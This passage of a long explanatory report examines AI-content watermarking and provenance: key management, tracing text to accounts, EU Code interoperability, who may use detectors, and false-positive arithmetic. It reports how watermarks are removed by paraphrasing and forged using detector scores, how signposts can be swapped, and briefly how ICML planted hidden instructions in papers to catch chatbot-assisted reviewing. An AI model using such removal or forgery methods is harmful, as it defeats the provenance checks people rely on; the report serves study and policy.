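To bring the overall rate back to 1%, the provider would have to set a false-positive rate of about 0.008% for each key, so detection would require longer texts. In the one-round example, a detector needs about 240 tokens to find half of marked passages with one key, and about 630 with 120 keys. Changing the key once a year would reduce the 630 to about 420, but each leak would affect a year's text. If the person asking knows roughly when the text appeared, the provider can avoid much of the extra length by testing only the keys from that period.

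When a provider closes, people can still check its old signatures, because the files contain the certificates and time-stamps. But if the company deletes its watermark keys, nobody can detect its watermarks again. If a liquidator sells the keys, the buyer can both detect and forge the watermarks, and publishing the keys would let everyone do both. It would be better for the company to deposit the keys and a working detector with an independent body while it is still financially healthy. That body would need money to run the detector for years after the company stopped paying.

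### One key, one per provider or one per customer

Providers can use the same watermarking method with different keys. Sharing a key would make detection simpler, but would also make every provider's security depend on the least careful one. At the other extreme, a provider could assign a separate key to each customer's account and hold it on the customer's behalf.

| | One key for the whole industry | One per provider | One per customer |
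|---|---|---|---|
| What someone with a leaked key can forge | A mark that implicates every provider | One provider's mark | One customer's mark |
| What a mark reveals | That some provider's system probably handled the text | Which provider | Which account |
| Keys to test | One | One for each provider | One for each account |

Per-customer keys make accidental matches much more likely. With a million accounts, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% would require a rate of one in 100 million for each key. The one-round detector would then need about 1,400 tokens to find half of marked passages. A provider could avoid testing so many keys by encoding an account number in the watermark, but either method would let it trace text to a customer.

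### Tracing text to an account

*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested how well such tracing works on 12 watermarks that encode no identity, nine for text (including SynthID-Text) and three for images. The researchers simulated up to 16 accounts, each with its own key, and gave every account prompts from the same pool so that the subject matter couldn't reveal the source.

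In the first case, an observer has all the keys and knows which account each one belongs to. The observer could be the provider or an authority the provider has given access to. The observer tests each output against every key and picks the account with the highest score, but names no account if that score is below the key's threshold. With 16 accounts and a 1% false-positive rate for each key, every method correctly identified the source of at least 96% of outputs.

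Aremu and colleagues then considered an outsider who has no keys or detector. This outsider collects text published under known accounts, trains a classifier on it, and uses the classifier to identify the source of other text. They tested this with KGW, an earlier text watermark that favours a set of words determined by the key. With 100 training examples from each of 16 accounts, the classifier chose the right account 11.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. With 4,000 examples from each, it was right 73% of the time. For images with Tree-Ring watermarks, accuracy was 91% with the same number of examples.

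Accuracy fell to near chance when Aremu and colleagues either removed the watermark or used the same key for all accounts. This is good evidence that the accounts were identifiable because of their separate keys rather than differences in content.

The threat from outsiders is still limited. Few people publish 4,000 AI-generated texts under one name, and Aremu and colleagues did not test whether the classifier still works after paraphrasing. They tested only one text method and one image method. The Tree-Ring "keys" differed in features such as the pattern's shape as well as in the secret number. They expect methods that preserve the model's word probabilities to reveal less to outsiders, but did not test this.

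Finding one particular person among many is even harder. In a separate test, a classifier found all 100 texts from a target account, but also wrongly attributed 48 of 1,500 texts from other accounts to it, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. If the target wrote one in every 1,000 anonymous texts, the classifier would flag about 32 texts by others for each correct match. That could produce a list of suspects, but would be poor evidence against any one of them.

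An observer who holds the keys is a more serious concern. Aremu and colleagues argue that per-customer keys create a risk that providers' existing logs of each account's requests do not, because the logs stay with the provider, whereas a watermark remains in the text wherever someone publishes it. An authority that received the keys for one fraud investigation could keep using them to identify the same customers' anonymous writing without asking the provider again. Aremu and colleagues demonstrate that this is possible but do not report that anyone has done it.

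Sharing a key among many customers removes most of this risk but makes abuse harder to trace. Changing each customer's key regularly helps only if the observer can't connect the old keys to the new ones. The EU Code already limits what detection services can use data for and how long they can keep it. Aremu and colleagues want similar limits on tracing, including rules on who may authorise it and a way for affected users to challenge it.

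### What an outside auditor could check

Auditors can test much of a signing system without seeing the secret key. They can compare files from several cameras to see whether the cameras share a certificate, and check whether the files include time-stamps and attached certificate-status responses. They can also give verification software a file whose certificate the CA has revoked. This test would have exposed the unsafe default settings in the Nikon case. But auditors need access to a company's equipment and records to learn how it stores its keys.

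Watermark keys are harder to audit. According to Phan and colleagues, when detection is private, outside auditors have to rely on the provider's interface or its own claims. An auditor can still save marked samples each year and submit them later to check whether the provider has kept its old keys, but detection results don't show who else has a copy of a key.

An auditor could look for per-customer keys by repeating the outsider experiment. With 4,000 outputs from each of 16 accounts, this would take 64,000 in total. If a classifier could tell the accounts apart when they used the same model, settings and prompts, the provider would need to explain the difference. A negative result wouldn't rule out separate keys, because the provider might be using ones that only its own detector can distinguish.

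Zero-knowledge proofs may offer a stronger test. They let a provider prove that it ran a detector correctly without revealing the key. A provider could first commit to one key, then prove that this key detects the watermark in text from accounts the auditor opened under different names. This would show that the accounts share a watermark, although the provider could still have added a second, hidden mark for each customer.

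## Finding the right record or detector among many

A fact-checker who receives a picture without metadata, or a paragraph pasted into an email, may want to know whether an AI system made it. A watermark might show this, but each provider's detector generally finds only that provider's watermark. By November 2026, 103 providers had signed the EU Code, and the fact-checker doesn't know which of them to ask.

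### Asking every detector

The obvious approach is to try them all. Suppose each detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* detectors wrongly reports a mark in an unmarked item is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A fact-checker who submitted a human-written article to 10 detectors would have a chance of about 10% of getting at least one report that AI wrote it. The chance would rise to about 39% with 50 detectors and 64% with all 103.

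Providers can prevent this with stricter thresholds, but their detectors will then miss more marked content. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The other figures in the table's last column are estimates based on that one, and they assume that the scores of marked and unmarked text follow bell curves of equal width.

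| Detectors | Chance of a false alarm at 1% each | Rate each needs for 1% overall | Marked passages found at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 53% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.02% | 36% |
| 103 | 64% | 0.01% | 29% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text. If 80% of marked passages exceed it, their average score is about 3.17 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. With 103 detectors, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% raises the threshold to 3.73, and only 29% of marked passages exceed that. Detecting 80% again would require passages of about 415 tokens.

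Detection drops more for edited text. According to Rijo, it falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. If that figure is also based on a 1% false-positive rate, the stricter threshold would reduce it to about 1%.

There are probably fewer than 103 separate detectors, because the Code lets a company rely on its model supplier's marks and detector. Images are also easier than text, because their watermarks can hold longer codes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) used Pixel Seal, an open image watermark from Meta with a 256-bit code, and counted an image as marked if more than 75% of the bits matched. An unmarked image that produced random bits would pass less than once in a trillion tries, so 103 such detectors would cause almost no false alarms. But the researchers knew which code to look for. A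 detector that has to read an unknown serial number can compare only the parts of the code that never change.

### Using a mark to find a lost manifest

A watermark can also lead to a fuller record. C2PA has published a standard way to recover a manifest after a platform has stripped it:

1. Before signing, the producer embeds an identifier in the picture as a watermark. The manifest records the identifier and the type of watermark, and the producer puts a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
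2. Later, someone's software finds the watermark in a copy that has no metadata, and reads the identifier.
3. The software sends the identifier to a lookup service for that type of watermark. The service returns the reference numbers of matching manifests, ten at most unless the software asks for more.
4. The software downloads a manifest and checks that it belongs to this picture.

A fingerprint can replace the watermark in this process. Either way, the lookup works only if someone kept a copy of the manifest, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using TrustMark with C2PA* points out.

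The last step guards against someone who copies a watermark from one picture to another. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with the picture's own fingerprint. This would expose a watermark moved to a picture of a different scene, but Young and colleagues warn that minor edits can alter a picture's meaning without altering its fingerprint.

The third step depends on finding the right lookup service. C2PA publishes a list of watermark and fingerprint types, which had 57 entries by 28 October 2026. Only nine entries, from six companies, include the address of a lookup service, and one of those is a demonstration that signs with test certificates. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a working service for the company's TrustMark watermark, but Adobe's entries don't give its address. Google and OpenAI have no entries, so the list doesn't help with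 SynthID.

A lookup can also filter out false alarms. One company on the list, AIDR Studio, marks AI-generated speech with an 8-bit company code and a 32-bit identifier. If its decoder read random bits from an unmarked clip, the company code would match once in 256 tries and, with a million clips in the register, the identifier would lead to a manifest about once in 4,300. The clip would pass both checks less than once in a million tries. SynthID-Text has no identifier to look up, so a lookup can't filter out its false alarms, which are the most troublesome.

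Recovery can also expose people who removed the metadata on purpose. A witness who strips the manifest from a video before posting it may not know that the video still carries a watermark linked to a stored copy of the manifest, which includes the time and place of filming. Repositories therefore need to let people delete or restrict their own records.

### The EU Code's four options

Signatories of the EU Code must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. Bontcheva and colleagues list four ways to do this, and each signatory can choose one or more.

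A standard query interface would let one program send the same request to every provider and read all the replies. Providers would keep their keys and run their own detectors, while a browser maker, newsroom or charity could run the program. Without any indication of a file's origin, the program has to query every provider, so they all learn that someone is checking the file. If a newsroom checks 1,000 files a day this way, each provider receives 1,000 requests, nearly all about other companies' content. Large providers can handle this load more easily than small ones.

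The interface would not solve the false-alarm problem either, because it standardises requests and not error rates. The routing program could correct for the number of detectors it queried if each reply included a score. But Young and colleagues advise against revealing the scores of general AI-content detectors, because an attacker can keep adjusting a file until its score falls. The same method works against watermarks. As a compromise, detectors could reply in a few broad bands. For example, one band could be for results that 1 in 100 unmarked items would produce, and another for results that only 1 in 10,000 would. The routing program could then ignore weak results when it had queried many providers.

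A signpost is an openly readable mark in the content that identifies which detector to use. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a demonstration by Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc. They used the open-source TrustMark watermark as a signpost to show which company's watermark was also in the image. A browser extension read the signpost, loaded the right decoder and retrieved the manifest.

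With a signpost, the fact-checker needs only one detector, and only one provider learns about the check. False alarms become rarer than 1%, because an unmarked item would have to trigger both the signpost reader and the detector. However, the fact-checker finds a marked item only if both marks survive. If 90% of signposts and 80% of the main watermarks survive, and the losses are independent, the fact-checker finds 72% of marked items.

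Signposts are also easy to forge, because the code that reads an open-source watermark usually comes with the code that writes it. Someone could replace OpenAI's signpost with Google's, and Google's detector would correctly find no Google watermark. Software could then try every other detector, but that would bring back the false alarms.

Plain text has little room for a signpost. Some text watermarks on C2PA's list hide information in invisible characters. WritersLogic, which makes two of them, also offers a text fingerprint that removes such characters before comparing passages. An email program that removed them would delete the signpost too. For pictures and sound, signposts favour small providers, which can add one cheaply, and whoever controls the format, so Adobe would have an early advantage if TrustMark became the standard.

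The Code's third option is a shared detector run by a consortium. The idea goes back to the first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), in which the European Commission asked for comments on "shared aggregated verifier(s)". A consortium could set all the thresholds together, allowing more false positives for a widely used chatbot than for one that few people use. The detector would then find more marked text than it would with equal thresholds and the same overall false-positive rate.

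The consortium's operator would see every file that people check, although the Code forbids keeping copies. If it also held its members' keys, one break-in could let a thief forge all their text watermarks. It could avoid this risk by forwarding files to the members' own systems, but then an outage at one member would leave a gap in the results. The founders would choose the software and decide how to share the costs. The Code requires them to admit any other signatory, including small companies, but doesn't require them to admit developers that haven't signed, such as xAI and Midjourney.

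The fourth option is anything that achieves comparable interoperability. This leaves room for better ideas, but checkers may have to support more systems. Freshfields describes the aim as verifying content without running each provider's detector in turn. If one provider offers a query interface, another uses a signpost and a third joins a consortium, a checker may have to support all three. The Code requires shared detectors to work with other solutions and states that query services should be able to use signposts. But according to the Code, only signed metadata had an established standard when the Code was published in June 2026.

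So far the companies have built parts of such a system. C2PA's lookup interface accepts either an identifier or a whole file, but it returns manifests, not watermark test results. OpenAI's *Content provenance* documents a checking service for images and audio that finds only OpenAI's own signals, even though OpenAI's watermark uses Google's SynthID. The Code provides for a voluntary taskforce of signatories to develop standards and exchange good practice. As of early December 2026, the taskforce does not appear to have published a common interface or detector.

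The best choice probably differs by medium. Images, audio and video have room for a marker identifying the right record or detector, which spares the checker most of the searching. Free-form text has almost no room for one, and its false alarms are hard to control unless someone sets the detectors' thresholds together, so a consortium suits it better.

### One registry or many

Signposts and watermark identifiers are useful only if software can find the service behind them. One organisation could store every manifest, or each company could keep its own. C2PA describes software that queries several well-known repositories. It also describes a separate index that records which repository holds each manifest. Young and colleagues leave the choice between central and decentralised storage to further research.

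| | One central store | Many stores, software asks each | Shared index, many stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | One operator sees every lookup | Many operators see every lookup | The index and one store see it |
| Cost | Someone must fund one very large archive | Each signer pays for its own, and checkers send many requests | As for many stores, plus a small index |
| Capture | The operator can refuse or delete anyone's records | Software makers decide which stores to ask | The index operator can hide a store but not erase its records |
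| Survival | Everything depends on one organisation | A store's records disappear if it closes | The same, unless signers keep copies in several stores |

An index would take much less storage than the records themselves. If each entry takes 100 bytes, an index of ten billion images takes one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. If each manifest takes 50 kilobytes, the manifests for those images take 500 terabytes.

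The index could also protect privacy by letting software send only the beginning of an identifier. With ten billion entries and random identifiers, about 9,500 entries would match any given first 20 bits. The index could return them all in roughly a megabyte, and the software would pick out the right one without revealing to the index which picture the user was checking. The repository would still see the request that followed.

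Having many separate repositories doesn't guarantee independence, because browsers may query only a few by default. A newsroom whose manifests are stored elsewhere would then be in much the same position as a website whose certificate authority is missing from the browser's root store. A shared index makes this less likely, but its operator needs clear rules for adding and removing repositories, and other organisations should be able to copy the index.

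Detectors, like records, can be lost. Under the EU Code, a signatory that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still find old marks. If the signatory closes, it must give any detector it developed itself to the market surveillance authorities, who could still check old content, though the public might not be able to. Saving the detector also doesn't save the manifests, and an identifier is useless once the only repository that holds its manifest is gone. The safest arrangement would be a shared index with each manifest kept in at least two stores, though this would at least double the storage needed.

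### When the signals disagree

A picture's manifest and watermark can contradict each other, so finding both doesn't settle where the picture came from. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with the open-weight model Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal watermarks. They signed the same images with two manifests. In one, they declared that AI had created the image. In the other, they recorded that the image had been edited with a photo editor and left out the field for its source.

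The Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify website described one image as AI-generated or as edited by a person, depending on which of two manifests came with it. Both manifests passed the cryptographic checks, and the site's only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' home-made certificate. The researchers didn't have to break any cryptography because, according to Nemecek and colleagues, the C2PA specification doesn't require signers to declare that AI made a picture.

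The researchers then tested a joint check that flags an image if it has both an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. The check correctly sorted all 3,500 images, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

This perfect score mostly reflects how well Pixel Seal survives mild editing, because comparing the two signals is trivial once software has read them correctly. The test used one image watermark and no photographs from real cameras, and all the watermarks came from the researchers. Many watermarks on C2PA's list can go on any content, including a photographer's own work, so finding one doesn't mean that AI made the picture. The checker also has to know what the watermark's owner uses it for.

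Nemecek and colleagues suggest that editing software should check for watermarks before it signs a new manifest. This would stop an honest editor from signing a misleading history. But like the fact-checker, the software would need to know which detectors to run on each imported picture.

Agreement between the signals can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make one trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool adds an accurate manifest and watermark, and a simple checker then reports that the photograph is AI-made or AI-modified. The joint check would find no contradiction. Young and colleagues recommend showing the original picture and the region that changed, so viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

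They also worked out which combinations of signals deserve high confidence. They assumed favourable conditions, in which Microsoft generates and signs the media in its own cloud, uses a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, and keeps linked records of all three. Of 60 possible combinations of results, 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file has a valid manifest or its watermark leads to a stored one, and the hash in that manifest matches the file exactly.

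An exact hash match is hard to get on social media, because a platform that strips a picture's metadata usually also recompresses it. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches, so Young and colleagues would not show the result to the public. In C2PA's example, by contrast, someone posts a screenshot of an AI-made picture, and a browser finds the watermark, retrieves the manifest and flags the screenshot as AI-generated.

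C2PA's approach makes more sense for a claim that AI was involved, because recompressing or cropping a picture doesn't undo its AI origin. But any later edit could change what a picture shows, so the stricter rule is better for a claim that a camera recorded a scene. A checking tool could therefore require an exact match for a camera signature but accept an approximate match for an AI mark, with a note that someone may have since altered the picture.

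OpenAI's service reports the manifest and the watermark separately and gives no overall verdict. The EU Code similarly requires detection results to show, where feasible, which kind of mark they rely on. But users still have to interpret the results. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service reports AI-generation credentials as detected if a manifest names OpenAI as the issuer, declares AI generation and is either trusted or merely valid. Read literally, this means that someone with a home-made certificate in OpenAI's name could get a positive result for a genuine photograph. A separate field would show the manifest as "valid" rather than "trusted", but few people know the difference.

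Two manifests can also conflict. Suppose someone replaces the manifest on a journalist's photograph but leaves the watermark, which links to the journalist's original manifest in a repository. C2PA suggests that a viewer might believe the stored version if the repository is trustworthy. But an attacker can also replace the watermark and store a false manifest under the new identifier, so a manifest's presence in a repository is weak evidence by itself. The signers and their trusted time-stamps are better evidence. If both manifests describe the same picture, the earlier time-stamp shows whose record existed first, although that could be the attacker's if the journalist signed the photograph late.

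The hardest conflict is between a trusted camera signature and an AI watermark. Suppose a news agency receives 10,000 photographs with valid camera signatures. Ten are AI-made pictures signed with a stolen key, and the watermark detector finds nine of them. If the detector's false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 genuine photographs, so only about 8% of the flagged pictures are AI-made. If the rate is 0.01%, it flags about one genuine photograph, and about 90% of the flagged pictures are AI-made. At the 1% rate, the agency should trust the camera signature over the watermark detector, but at the 0.01% rate it should hold back a flagged picture until someone has examined the original file.

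A manifest that doesn't mention AI should carry less weight than a camera signature, because leaving out a field is easy. If a reliable AI watermark contradicts such a manifest, the checking tool should report that AI was probably involved and show both signals.

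## Who may check for a watermark

A fact-checker who knows which provider's detector to use may still lack permission to use it. As of December 2026, anyone can check whether a picture came from OpenAI's tools, but only people and organisations that OpenAI has approved can check whether a paragraph did.

Providers have two reasons to restrict access to a detector. Unlimited queries give feedback to anyone trying to remove or imitate the mark, and people may trust the results too much. According to Rijo, OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

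A closed detector lets the provider judge its own output. The provider sets the detection threshold, decides who may use the detector and, as Nemecek and colleagues point out in *Watermarks Without Verification*, settles disputes about the results. If someone has used its chatbot to write a defamatory article, the provider has little to gain from confirming it. A closed detector also requires people to send the provider the text they want checked. *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a journalist, court or auditor should be able to check a document without sending it to the company that may have generated it.

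### How much a public detector helps an attacker

Providers have mostly assumed that a public text detector would be dangerous. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by researchers at Meta, measured the danger by testing four versions of two text watermarks on answers from an open-weight model. Simulated attackers had either no detector, one that answered only yes or no, or one that scored every token. They tried to remove the mark by rewriting marked answers, and to forge it on human-written answers.

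| What the attacker can see | Successful removals | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Yes or no | 81–99% | 0.3–1.1% |
| A score for every token | More than 99% | 39–79% |

The ranges cover the four versions, and the forgery figures are for the better of two attacks on each. Rewriting removed most marks even when the attacker had no access to a detector, so keeping the detector secret protects a text watermark less than providers' caution suggests. A yes-or-no answer from the detector raised the removal rate by 4 to 11 percentage points and let the attacker stop sooner, which kept the text slightly closer to the original. Forgery was rare unless the detector gave detailed scores. Milis and colleagues found that revealing a single numerical score for the whole text is about as risky as revealing a score for every token.

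This is a fair argument for a public detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer. It is weaker for OpenAI's and Anthropic's own systems, whose settings the researchers could not test, and it doesn't address the worry that people will misread the answers.

Milis and colleagues also propose publishing half of a detector. The provider uses two keys and picks one at random for each token, then publishes one key and keeps the other. An attacker with the public key can strengthen or weaken only the public half of the mark. The provider, who can measure both halves, notices that they no longer match. In the tests, the strongest forgery method fooled the detector on almost every text, but comparing the two halves caught most forgeries.

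This would give readers a weaker detector. If only half the tokens carry the signal it detects, the average score of marked text rises only half as far above that of unmarked text. Since chance variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the length, a passage would have to be about four times as long to give equally strong evidence. Readers with only the public key would still accept a forgery until they asked the provider.

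### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

Access is fairly open for images and sound. In November 2025, Google began letting anyone upload an image to its Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. OpenAI launched a public website for checking images in May 2026. In July it added audio and an interface that lets other companies build the check into their own software. Anthropic offers a free Content Checker for the signed manifests on files that Claude produces.

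For text, by contrast, researchers and expert organisations have been able to apply to use OpenAI's detector since 5 October 2026, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

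Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. The company lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups among those eligible. It also admits selected businesses that must check their own Claude output for marks to comply with the AI Act.

In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a portal that covers text, images, audio and video. It started with early testers and a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google has also released detection software for SynthID-Text that anyone can run, but without Google's secret key it can't find the mark in text from Gemini.

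The EU Code broadly allows these policies. It commits signatories to providing a free detector, and Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, expected that AI companies would have to offer free checks to every EU citizen. But for free-form text, the Code lets signatories restrict access to verified experts. Anthropic says EU law requires it to serve the kinds of organisation on its list. The list doesn't include private individuals, so a pupil couldn't check their own essay for Claude's mark, although their school could.

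The exception covers the kind of content that people most often want to check, and which has no metadata they could use instead. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) complains that the law's promise of clear information depends on detectors that most people cannot access. On 2 December, the day the grace period for older systems ended, EUobserver reported that large companies were still struggling to give people a way to check text. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who designed an early text watermark while working at OpenAI, as saying he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

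Institutions that lack a detector sometimes devise their own checks. The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who broke the rules by giving the papers to a chatbot. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed hundreds of violations, but that the organisers knew reviewers could easily avoid the trap once they knew about it.

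### What a positive result is worth

OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, changes the odds between words that would both fit. Xiang Li, the technical paper's first author, gave a simplified example to a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose the model is equally likely to say that today's weather is "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the odds stay the same, but someone who knows the key can count how often the text uses the words that key favours.

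A stronger preference makes the watermark easier to find but leaves the model less freedom, so repeated answers to one prompt may become more alike. textGrain's designers measure this loss and limit it. Li warned that settings tuned for English can't be applied to Chinese unchanged.

The 80% detection rate for 200-token passages comes from OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The rate was 95% for 400-token passages. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, and editing reduced it further. In a test on 400-token passages, the detector found 92% of unedited passages, 66% of those with a tenth of their words replaced by synonyms, and 17% of those with a quarter replaced.

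These figures do not tell a reader how likely a flagged text is to carry the mark. That also depends on how many of the texts being checked are marked in the first place. If *s* is the marked share, and the detector finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the chance that a positive result is right is:

0.8*s* / (0.8*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*))

If 1,000 of 10,000 passages, each 200 tokens long, are marked, the detector flags 800 of them and 90 of the 9,000 unmarked passages, so a positive result is right about 90% of the time. If only 100 are marked, it flags 80 of them and 99 of the 9,900 unmarked passages, so a positive result is right about 45% of the time, and most of the people whose passages are flagged are wrongly suspected.

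The share of text that is watermarked can differ a lot between places. OpenAI is adding the watermark to ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, while business customers elsewhere have to switch it on. A teacher in Ohio whose students all use ChatGPT may still receive very few watermarked essays, so a positive result there would be weaker evidence than the same result in Dublin.

Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than finding a few more marked texts. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026) reports that the company's new detector found 91–95% of marked 256-token responses at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%.

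| Detector and text | Chance a positive is right if 10% of texts are marked | If 1% are marked |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, 200 tokens, unedited | 90% | 45% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens, a quarter of words replaced | 65% | 15% |
| Mistral, 256 tokens, unedited | 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that each detector meets its target rate in ordinary use, which outsiders can't check. They also can't easily compare the detectors, because each company chose its own texts and settings. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. Mistral found that its own method outperformed both textGrain and SynthID-Text.

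### What outsiders can verify

Nemecek and colleagues wrote *Watermarks Without Verification* after Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 set off protests from users. They collected the claims made by users and providers and sorted them by what it would take to settle each one.

Outsiders can already test a few of the claims providers make about their watermarks. Anthropic said it added no hidden characters, which anyone can check by inspecting the text, and that claim held up. Other claims need the provider's help. To find out whether the watermark makes Claude's writing worse, researchers would need answers from the same model with and without it, and Anthropic does not let users turn it off. Some claims need an auditing institution, which doesn't exist yet. For instance, only an auditor with access to a provider's internal systems could confirm whether it uses a separate key for each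 customer.

Because the researchers couldn't test Claude or Gemini, they tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one watermarked answer and one unmarked answer from the same random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. They also generated a second unmarked answer from a different seed to measure how much two ordinary answers to the same prompt differ. They did the same with 364 programming problems, making ten attempts at each.

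Before the runs, they set how large a difference they would count as negligible. For prose, they allowed a change of 5% either way in perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. They also had a model choose between the marked and unmarked answers without labels showing which was which, and allowed it to pick the marked one 45% to 55% of the time. For code, they allowed a difference of five percentage points in the share of programs that passed their tests.

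| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of marked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Working code, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Working code, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The watermark affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it made no measurable difference with Gemma, but Llama did about three percentage points worse with it, and the margin of error extended just past the five-point limit. The watermark may therefore make code slightly worse, but users' fears that it would ruin their code were mostly unfounded.

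Detection was the weak point. Nemecek and colleagues report low detection rates on prose. They also report how often a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 78% of the time for Gemma's prose and 82% for Llama's, but only 55% and 57% for their code. Most of the programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

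The study used only two fairly small models and English prompts, and a model stood in for human readers. It tells people a good deal about SynthID-Text and rather little about Claude. Nemecek and colleagues regard that gap as the real failure of governance, and set out five requirements for closing it:

1. Providers release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score and the thresholds it uses.
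2. They disclose how strongly they apply the watermark, whether they switch it off for predictable text such as code, and how much of their output this affects.
3. An accredited body audits how they manage keys. Providers also publish who may use the detector and its error rates, and people can dispute a result without depending on the provider alone.
4. Everyone tests watermarks under one protocol and reports results by language and type of content.
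5. Providers accept texts through a common interface and return scored answers with stated error rates.

A provider could easily meet the first two on its own. Producing matched outputs takes little more than a configuration switch. OpenAI has partly met them by publishing a technical paper and promising to release textGrain as open source, although outsiders won't be able to tell from the code alone which settings ChatGPT uses. The other three need an auditor, a protocol and a forum that no single company can supply. The AI Act lets the Commission impose common rules if it finds a code of practice inadequate, but the Commission has found this one adequate.

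The call for a scored detector conflicts with Milis and colleagues' results, because scores make forgery easy. Nemecek and colleagues themselves suggest avoiding this by giving scores only to accredited parties. The public could then get a yes-or-no answer, and auditors could see the scores behind it.

### Detectors that need no secret

A better watermark might remove the need to choose who may check for it. Fu and colleagues distinguish public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can run it but only the provider can create a mark that passes. Digital signatures already provide public verifiability for files, so an obvious idea is to hide a signature in the choice of words.

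A signature is a long string that the checker has to recover exactly, so changing a few words can break it. Predictable text may not have room for it. Milis and colleagues conclude that no existing scheme of this kind is robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

In DHMark, the scheme Fu and colleagues propose, the provider signs a short record and puts it in a public registry instead of hiding a whole signature in the text. Software expands the record into many yes-or-no values, and each word the model could choose next counts as a vote on one of them. The model is more likely to choose words whose votes match these values. A checker uses public information to count the votes in a text and compares the totals with the signed records. Some words can change without spoiling the result, because the checker needs only a clear majority.

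In a test with 30 prompts, DHMark detected at least 97% of marked texts after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse. It flagged none of the 30 unmarked texts, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 10%, so the result is far too uncertain to justify accusing anyone.

DHMark also doesn't fully prevent forgery. A forger can't add a record to the registry without the provider's signing key, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can compute the votes, someone could write new text to fit an existing record. Someone could also paste a marked passage into a longer document. The test would correctly detect the mark in that passage, but the result would be misleading about the document as a whole.

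### Keys that work for one subject

Huang and colleagues keep detection private but divide it up. They worry that an ordinary detection key works on everything. If a company gave its compliance team a key for checking published reports, the team could also use it on colleagues' private drafts. Someone with a general key could also scan a person's public posts to learn which subjects that person needs AI help with.

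In one attribute-based scheme, software labels each output, for example by subject, and derives the watermark from the label and a master key. The provider can then issue a limited key that detects the watermark only in text with certain labels. To the holder, marked text with any other label looks the same as unmarked text.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a conference where each area chair, who oversees the papers in one field, receives a key for that field. Authors don't receive keys, so they can't keep editing a paper until the detector stops finding the watermark. If a chair's key leaks, only papers in that field are at risk. Huang and colleagues admit that the chair can still misuse the key within the field.

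The scheme depends on software giving an edited text the same label as the original. The same key may also be able to test both a student's chemistry coursework and the chemistry posts on their personal blog. Limited keys would suit a regulator or a university with a narrow task, but they would not make the provider more accountable, because it would still assign the labels and decide who gets a key.

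### What a wrongly flagged writer needs

If a university checks 20,000 essays that students wrote without AI, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 200 of them, and one with a 0.1% rate will flag about 20. Students whose essays are wrongly flagged need a way to challenge the result.

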